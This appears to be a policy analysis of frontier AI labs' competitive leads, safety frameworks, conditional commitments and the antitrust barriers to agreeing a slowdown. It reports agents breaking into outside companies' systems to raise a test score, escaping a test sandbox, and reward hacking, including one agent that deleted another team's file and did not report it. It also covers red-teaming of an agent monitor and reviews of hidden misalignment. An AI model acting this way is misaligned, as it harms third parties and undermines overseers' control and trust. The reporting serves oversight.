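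### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

On December 3, 2026, Raschka estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models. Barry estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity. Both estimates measure the time since the leading closed models had the same score. The open-weight models in both are Chinese, so the estimates are also some evidence of China's position. Artificial Analysis's index compares the best American and Chinese models directly, but converting the 18-point gap between them into months requires knowing how fast the index has been rising.

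Looking back in this way gives the right catch-up time only if the follower moves as fast as the leaders did. If Moonshot moved half as fast, it would need 186 days to reach today's frontier. Internal models add to the gap. If an American lab's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, and Moonshot publishes everything immediately, the 93-day gap becomes about six months. Chip export controls may widen it further. Theft of a leading model's weights could close it almost immediately.

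A lab that planned a pause around either estimate could therefore find that it had much more time than it thought, or much less.

### Spending a lead

Spending a lead means giving up some of it in exchange for safety. A lab that is four months ahead could hold back for three months and still be one month ahead if its rivals don't speed up.

The simplest way to use a lead is to delay a release. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model generally. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours called this a costly decision, in a passage that *Against credulous AI hype* quotes and disputes. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, and Wiblin thought Mythos could push it into the hundreds of billions. His estimate is an extrapolation, and a lab may also hold back a large model for commercial reasons, such as a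 lack of chips to serve it. Anthropic later launched Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model that it had made safe for general use, so it had postponed at least some of the revenue rather than losing it.

Delaying a release protects the public from misuse by customers. It protects much less against a model that is dangerous inside the lab, because staff can keep using it, including to build its successor. If they do, the lab gives up revenue but little or none of its lead in capability. To use that lead for safety, the lab has to slow the research itself.

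A lab can use its lead to improve safety by moving people and computing power over from capabilities. At OpenAI, the documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident in July. Some of it came from researchers who moved over from other work, and some from new hires, who cost the company money but don't necessarily reduce its lead. The figure measures only hours worked, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's models became safer.

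Testing takes time too. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so the eight days between the release of Fable 5.2 and Epoch's report of a tie might not have been enough for one measurement. A lead of 4.3 months, or nearly 19 weeks, would cover a review as long as METR's 11-week review at Anthropic and leave more than seven weeks to fix any problems.

### When AI does much of the research

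If AI makes safety researchers twice as productive, they can do as much work in a three-month delay as they used to do in six months. This is a reason to save a lead until AI can help most. But if AI also doubles the pace of capability research, a rival that doesn't delay makes six months' worth of progress in the same three months.

The two effects can be combined. Let L be the lead in index points, c the rival's speed in points per month, and s the amount of safety work the lab does in a month, measured in months at the old pace. Before the rival catches up, a lab that stops capability work completely can do

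(L / c) × s

months' worth of safety work. Here is what a five-point lead buys, if a rival at normal speed gains 14 points a year:

| Rival's speed | Speed of safety work | Time until the rival catches up | Safety work done, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 4.3 months | 4.3 months |
| 1.9 times normal | Normal | 2.3 months | 2.3 months |
| 1.9 times normal | 1.9 times normal | 2.3 months | 4.3 months |
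| 1.9 times normal | 3 times normal | 2.3 months | 6.8 months |

The 1.9 figure is METR's estimate for Anthropic's capabilities, and the speeds of safety work are illustrative. If AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, the lab can do the same amount of safety work during its lead as it could before the speedup, but the lead lasts about half as long. The lab gains only if AI speeds up its safety research more than its rivals' capability research.

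It is far from clear that a lab's more capable AI would speed up its safety research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much weaker at choosing goals. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and evaluating models. Safety testing also needs such environments. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the company's safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas in their work on its latest models.

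The parts of a project that AI speeds up least limit how much faster the whole can go. If experiments take up half of a project and AI makes them ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Something similar may be happening at Anthropic. The Indian Express reported that, in informal polls and interviews, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. Yet METR found that capabilities were improving only about twice as fast as before. Some safety work, such as watching how a model behaves over weeks of use, may be hard to speed up at all.

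Faster research also shortens the time between models. Rodriguez points out that this leaves less time to verify each model before it helps build the next. A lab that saves its lead for later may find that the lead is only weeks long when it most needs to check its own AI's work.

### Do labs spend their leads on safety?

A sceptic would say that a lab always finds a reason to use its lead to stay ahead. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 gives this view some support. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) pointed out that Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12, while METR was still examining Anthropic, whose progress had doubled in speed. Anthropic finished training another model that autumn. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, so its unreleased models were helping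 it go faster.

METR was not certain of any of this. It judged overall that progress had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data came in. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong.

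Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted many of METR's conclusions. He promised the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, along with new steps to strengthen safety and security. Anthropic can also argue that it might have gone faster, or that its safety work sped up as well. Outsiders can't easily check either argument. But a lab whose capabilities are improving twice as fast as a year ago is not slowing down in any ordinary sense. If it is using up a lead, it should be able to identify something it did later, or with fewer chips, than it could have.

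OpenAI has proposed one way to make such claims easier to check. In November it published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI asked other labs to publish the same figures and suggested using them to track the pace of development, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Before any release, such figures could show whether development was slowing. They would not capture progress in later stages of training, and they are comparable between labs only if every lab tests on the same text.

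## Should a lab keep safety commitments that its rivals do not match?

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards it will have in place at each level of model capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote its own and can rewrite it. All three labs now let their rivals' conduct affect what they will do, but in quite different ways.

### Rivals in the three frameworks

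OpenAI reserves the right to do less if a rival does less. When it announced the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. That last condition is weak, since almost any safeguard is more protective than none, so the main constraint is the judgement about overall risk. Under the framework, the company's leadership makes such decisions and a committee of the board oversees them. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause on rivals.

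The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic ended that approach when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. It still recommends safeguards to the whole industry, but wrote in the July 2026 version that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

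Anthropic does make some commitments that depend on competitors. The two that can require a delay concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
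- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless competitor, because Anthropic is then not clearly ahead and not every competitor is careful. Yet a delay might matter most in such a race. The second commitment also becomes less likely to apply as the number of competitors grows. If four rivals each had an independent 80% chance of being demonstrably careful, all four would be careful only 41% of the time. Anthropic clarified in April 2026, after readers of the new policy raised the point, that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but it has not committed to pausing in a race like this.

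Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind considers rivals mainly when it decides how much risk is acceptable. It reasons that the extra risk from releasing its own model is "likely low" if other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. It can also judge its security for model weights adequate if that security matches what others apply to similar models.

Google DeepMind recommends level 4 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND for a model that could do all the work of any of the company's AI research teams at about the same cost. Of Google's measures, this one depends most on other labs, because if only one lab improves its security, a thief can steal a similar model from another. Google DeepMind says this level of security "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

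### When a rival's carelessness cancels a safeguard

A lab that refuses to help criminals with weapons protects the public very little if a rival's equally capable model helps anyone who asks, because a criminal needs only one model that will help. Refusing protects the public more when the rival's model is less capable. Barry estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, so a leading lab's safeguards could still keep its newest abilities from criminals for about half a year.

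Misalignment is different, because one lab's dangerous model does not make another's any less dangerous. In the earlier example, where three labs each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, making one lab perfectly safe cut the total risk by about 4.5 percentage points. If the other two labs had each had a 1% chance, it would have cut the total by 4.9 points. A lab's care therefore reduces the total risk nearly as much when its rivals are careless as when they are careful. Google DeepMind's framework is consistent with this, since it includes other companies' safeguards among the factors for judging misuse but not among those for misalignment.

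So "our rivals don't do it" is a fairly good reason to drop some misuse safeguards, but a poor reason to drop checks on a model's own behaviour. A lab can still argue that such checks would make it fall behind the frontier, but the strength of that argument should depend on how long the checks take.

### Three ways to promise

**An unconditional promise** binds a lab whatever its rivals do, as Anthropic's original pause commitment did. It sends the strongest signal, because the lab gives up its best excuse for breaking the promise, that its rivals did not make the same one. Outsiders can check it if the lab words it precisely and publishes the facts. In 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. A promise of "adequate" safeguards is much harder to check, because the lab decides what is adequate.

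Rivals have no reason to slow down in return for an unconditional promise, since they benefit from the lab's restraint either way. The lab may also rewrite the promise once keeping it becomes burdensome. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed a threshold in AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks anyway, but two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. It said it did so because of the collective nature of the risk. The timing doesn't disprove that, but a sceptic would have expected a rewrite at about the point when the commitment became harder to keep.

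**A conditional promise**, such as Anthropic's commitments about competitors, gives rivals something in return for being careful. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep to a safe pace in much the same way, because each responds to what the other does. But the condition concerns other companies' private work. To check the promise, an outsider would need to know how good every lab's safeguards are and what the lab that made the promise believed about them. If every lab promises to be as careful as the others but first waits for proof that they are being careful, none of them has to do anything.

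Events in November 2026 showed how hard such a promise is to check. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in a share-offering document dated November 10 that it had met its automated-research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and did not think that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had crossed the threshold. If one of those future models was imminent, half of the condition for a leader's delay was met. The other half required clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, and a week later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", which left outsiders unable to tell whether its promise required a delay.

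**A promise to publish a justification** lets a lab depart from its standard if it explains why. OpenAI's clause is partly of this kind. Anthropic has a more detailed version for cases where it defends going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Its report must then compare its safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report, which normally needs approval from only the chief executive and one other officer.

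With this kind of promise, rivals and governments can expect to hear about a retreat. Few people can check whether a lab's explanation is right, though anyone can see whether it has published one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a rare attempt to check one. METR, which saw a private version of Anthropic's August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had publicly said that its research had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's review.

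This promise fails most obviously if a lab departs from its standard and keeps quiet about it. It could also fail if the lab comes to treat writing the explanation as permission to depart. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, makes the related complaint that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves open how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

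A lab can make some safety commitments unconditional and others conditional on what its rivals do. It makes sense to promise unconditionally to check its own models' behaviour, because those checks keep most of their value even if rivals do nothing. For very costly security, a conditional promise makes more sense, at least if someone can verify what the other labs have done. A lab should also publish its reasons whenever it departs from a commitment, since this is little burden unless it has something to hide.

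### The race to the top

A lab that keeps every promise may still do harm by competing at the frontier. Anthropic's answer is what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a successful lab can show that a responsible practice is feasible, and competition for staff, and sometimes for customers and good press, then pushes others to adopt it. He does not mean that careful labs should hurry to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other labs can also use the safety techniques that a successful lab publishes, and its public analyses of risk can help outsiders oversee the industry.

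A lab at the frontier can also do safety research on the most capable models. In October 2026, Anthropic finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic wanted the system to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. A company without a frontier model and similar safeguards would have had little to test. But METR learned a good deal about Anthropic's research without training a frontier model of its own, so outsiders can do some safety research if they have access to a frontier lab.

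The case against is that the careful lab speeds up the race and becomes less careful under pressure. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reviews the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaints about the company, which include its deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, its chip design team, its heavy spending on accelerating AI research, the end of its unilateral commitments, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". That comment is hard to reconcile with Amodei's November essay, where he concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a lab that isn't leading, though less powerfully. If he is right, a lab could give up first place, keep some of its influence, and push the field forward less.

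Amodei answered Calvin with his own list. Anthropic had delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China, filtered biology questions very aggressively, and clashed with the Defense Department. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, though he thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. The two lists are compatible, because a company can make real sacrifices and still speed up the field.

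### What rivals copied

The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for a race to the top. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, written before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, counts twelve developers with such policies. According to GovAI, the frameworks also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic can't take all the credit, since METR had already introduced the idea. Anthropic also later dropped the most demanding part of its first version, the firm commitment to pause. Google DeepMind, the third company to adopt a framework, still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

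The commitment to embed evaluators spread faster. OpenAI made it soon after Anthropic did, and the White House's September accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. But Mowshowitz finds that neither lab has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. He also sees a weakness in Amodei's method of using recruiting to spread good practices. Candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

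Labs may also copy less demanding practices. To comply with California's law, Anthropic wrote a second, separate framework, which Calvin calls weaker than its main policy and the first of its kind. He objects that the framework does not bind the company on internal use of its models. OpenAI has also published a separate document on its legal obligations, while calling its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic, since both companies face the same law.

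According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic continued to support export controls on AI technology while OpenAI stopped supporting them.

The example in which a lab gave up the most is too recent to judge. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). More than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American labs are often only a few months apart.

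This kind of evidence was missing earlier in the autumn, when Anthropic called for a slower pace while its own research sped up. The company had no clear public lead over OpenAI, so it seems to have done more than its conditional commitments required. If OpenAI or Google delays a training run in response, that will be better evidence for the race to the top than a dozen frameworks, because they will lose time by doing it. So far, rivals have copied the practices that required little sacrifice, and have sometimes weakened them.

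### How differently the models behave

Labs' promises are easier to compare than their models' behavior, but some data on behavior is now available. On December 1, 2026, the safety start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. For each of 20 models, the tracker reports the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

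In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that an agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
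|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table mean little. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the difference between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's. It could not account for a score of 50% or 60%.

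The results don't show whose safety framework works best. Google's models score from 8.0% to 62.8%, a range that a company-wide policy can hardly explain. All three frameworks also address severe harm, not everyday cheating. Customers dislike agents that fake their work or delete other people's files, so a lab has a commercial reason to reduce cheating even if it doesn't care about safety. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a lab would give up revenue or time to be careful.

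The ranking also depends on which behaviour Gray Swan measures. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best in a test of prompt injection, where attackers hide malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Attackers compromised them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself, though it developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates.

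Gray Swan argues that cheating when little is at stake points to larger problems when the stakes are higher (reported in Cawley 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). That is plausible, but the cheating test can't confirm it because the test covers ordinary tasks. The test also doesn't cover models that labs keep for internal use, the security of model weights, or what a lab does when a rival overtakes it.

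Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start another race to the top. If the next models from Google and xAI cheat much less, publicity may be part of the reason, but customer pressure could produce the same improvement.

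## Can rival labs agree to slow down?

Anthropic decided on its own to delay training by six weeks. Its rivals are free to ignore that delay, whereas an agreement would bind them too. In September 2026 the heads of the four biggest labs publicly said they wanted a slower pace, but they have announced no common limit, and some of their customers are suing them over those statements.

### How four labs came to endorse a slower pace

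In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other companies to get a higher score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

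People disagree about what the incident means. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that it unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would. He says the main things missing were the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two critics of apocalyptic thinking, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own will, though it accepts that such tools can do terrible damage.

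Whether the fault was OpenAI's alone matters more for an agreement. If it was, OpenAI can fix it without the other labs, but if it came from training methods that every lab uses, the others could have similar incidents. Amodei takes the second view. He says that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every lab should act as if this one had happened to it.

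On July 28, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Amodei. Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company, as Mowshowitz recorded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down without calling for a slowdown. In a personal comment, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, urged labs to start designing the mechanisms for this voluntarily, before the US government got involved. Meta's Shengjia Zhao warned that pacing would work only if it were international and that a bad version could make things worse.

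In his September 12 essay, Amodei turned this into his three-step plan, which runs from embedded evaluators to coordination between states. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two, if labs used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Christiano, for a different reason, thinks labs should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down sharply later, when it matters most.

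Altman replied the same day in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). He agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to give evaluators the same employee-like access. Elon Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Hassabis had already proposed a "Frontier AI Standards Body" in July to test models before release, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government.

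Altman's promise about evaluators was specific enough for outsiders to check later. His agreement about the pace was not.

### What the labs have done since

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that the outside evaluator METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

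Other evaluators get less. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is developing a middle tier, whose evaluators will see more and can publish without approval. These terms took some bargaining, and Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

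In October, OpenAI was still "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI had also just fired three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says all three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, evaluators learn much less if staff are afraid to talk to them, and METR has asked labs to allow private interviews.

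OpenAI has given outsiders access for shorter periods. METR reported on October 22 that one of its employees and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. That assessment covered a single month.

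No public measurement shows that any lab has slowed down. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran until late October, found the opposite. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training again in late September, after its agents escaped a secure test environment for a second time. Both pauses followed accidents, so they show that OpenAI will stop when something goes wrong, but not that it has chosen a slower pace.

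Anthropic's six-week delay is a deliberate slowdown, but it would be hard to detect from outside the company. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Evaluators inside Anthropic could confirm the delay by checking when the training run starts.

### What would an agreement limit?

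The labs would first have to choose something to limit. Each obvious candidate leaves a gap:

| Limit on | What it would slow | What it would miss | What an embedded evaluator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The largest training runs | Progress from better methods | The size and start date of each run |
| Internal use | Work done by a risky new model | Work done by people and older models | Who uses the model, and for what |
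| Release dates | Misuse by customers | Everything that happens before release | Little that outsiders can't see |
| Automated research | The feedback loop from AI to better AI | Progress from human ideas or more chips | How much computing power research agents use |

Release dates are the easiest of these to check, but a limit on them would have had little effect on the three unreleased models Anthropic had in early November. A limit on training compute would also not have covered much of what happened at Anthropic, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

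Automated research is closest to the danger that worries Amodei, but it's hard to define. An engineer who asks Claude to fix a bug in training code is using AI to improve AI. Labs could instead cap the computing power that research agents use, which is easier to measure. They would have to keep lowering the cap, since better agents do more with the same chips.

The labs could also limit how fast their models' scores rise, for example to 14 index points a year. But a lab that secretly went twice as fast would be only 3.5 points over the limit after three months. That is roughly the margin of error on one model's score, so the other labs might not have noticed by then. In the worked example of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that only barely prefer pacing to racing can keep pacing only if they notice a breach within about three months.

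In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the related work, and the other labs pause theirs when they hear of it. They resume once they have studied the capability and met agreed safety thresholds. A lab that fails a test therefore falls less far behind its rivals than if it had paused alone, which gives it less reason to hide the failure. But the scheme doesn't slow labs down until a model fails, and it depends on tests that catch the danger in time.

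### Checking and punishing

Embedded evaluators can check whether a lab is keeping to an agreed limit. Rivals only need to know whether the lab stayed within it, so an evaluator could publish that verdict without revealing how many chips the lab used. METR's terms at Anthropic might allow this if a lab's speed counts as one of its "practices". Whether it counts matters because Anthropic redacts information that could help its rivals go faster, and details about pace often could.

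There are also few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks, which Anthropic used as a comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners. Six people could probably confirm the dates and sizes of a few training runs, but they could hardly follow everything that thousands of research agents do.

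Evaluators who work at several labs can apply the same standard to each, but they become a target for anyone who wants the labs' secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case.

Evaluators can't respond to a breach themselves. The simplest response is for the other labs to speed up again, which each can do without anyone's permission. But that ends the agreement, so a false alarm would be very harmful. Suppose evaluators check four compliant labs every quarter, and each check has a 2% chance of producing a false accusation. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then about 28%. A sensible agreement would give the accused lab a few weeks to explain or correct the problem before the others could speed up.

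Tougher penalties face legal obstacles. US courts generally won't enforce a contract whose own terms violate antitrust law. If the other labs jointly pressed chip suppliers to cut off the offender, that could itself be an illegal boycott.

### How much could METR see at Anthropic?

METR's reviews in the autumn of 2026 show how much outside reviewers can check in practice. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophe.

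Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict on October 20. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. That reason gets weaker as models improve. They put much less weight on alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

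The review also came late, 97 days after July 15, the date of the models the report covered. At the 3.6-month doubling time Kinniment and colleagues estimated, the length of tasks AI can do grows by a factor of about 1.8 in 97 days.

For this review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic didn't do so or redact anything, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even this limited access was useful, because examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

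For its November assessment, METR had far more access, but its researchers still disagreed. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz records that Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Most of the researchers involved leaned the other way. If experts with months of internal data can't agree on whether a lab has crossed a threshold, that threshold is a poor basis for a treaty between rivals. A cap on chip-hours would be a cruder measure, but two evaluators would probably agree on whether a lab had exceeded it.

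The evaluator METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the labs, although they give it access and free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and a lab under a binding agreement would have a strong reason to prefer a lenient one.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

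The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two labs that agree to slow down might violate this ban, though a lab that slows down on its own doesn't. A court can infer an agreement from what the labs say and do, even if they sign nothing.

Courts judge such agreements in two main ways. The per se rule makes some agreements between competitors illegal whatever the reasons for them, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or cut output to keep prices high. Under the rule of reason, which covers most other agreements, the court looks at the actual effects. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition. If the companies then show that it also benefits competition, the plaintiff can still win by showing that they could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

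An agreement to release fewer models looks a lot like a cut in output. An agreement to slow research is a less clear case, because research isn't a product for sale, and a court might well apply antitrust law's rule of reason. The agreement could still be illegal under that standard. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled by promising to stop.

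The labs would argue that their delay would make AI safer, whereas the carmakers' delay made the air dirtier. A 1978 Supreme Court ruling, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, makes that defence difficult. The engineers' society had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court did not accept that the dangers of competition could justify restricting it. Labs that defended joint pacing on the grounds that competition makes them rush would be making a very similar argument.

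Shared safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law. If the labs agree on a common test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons, customers learn something useful, and each lab can still try to pass as quickly as possible. Courts usually judge standards under the rule of reason and ask whether the standard has a sound technical basis or mainly keeps rivals out. But a standard can also limit output. If the labs choose a test they know nobody can pass before June, they have in effect agreed not to release before June.

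Exchanging information is risky too. If labs tell each other when they plan to train or release models, a court may treat this as evidence of an agreement, and the exchange itself can be illegal if it weakens competition. The risk is usually lower when an independent body collects the information and shares only old or combined figures. Embedded evaluators could do this, but with only four labs, combined figures would still reveal a lot about each one, and old figures are of little use for catching a breach.

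### The lawsuit and the waiver

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers across the country. They object to the "shortcut" of collective restraint (Huamani, 2026), but not to a lab slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation.

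The plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July statement. That is probably their weakest evidence, because US law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for something, even a rule that would limit competition. The posts of September 12 are harder for the labs to explain, because four rivals publicly backed the same proposal on the same day. Similar behaviour by competitors still isn't enough to prove an agreement, and the labs can answer that supporting an essay didn't commit them to any particular speed. They can also point out that Anthropic was speeding up at the time, which makes it hard to show that subscribers lost anything.

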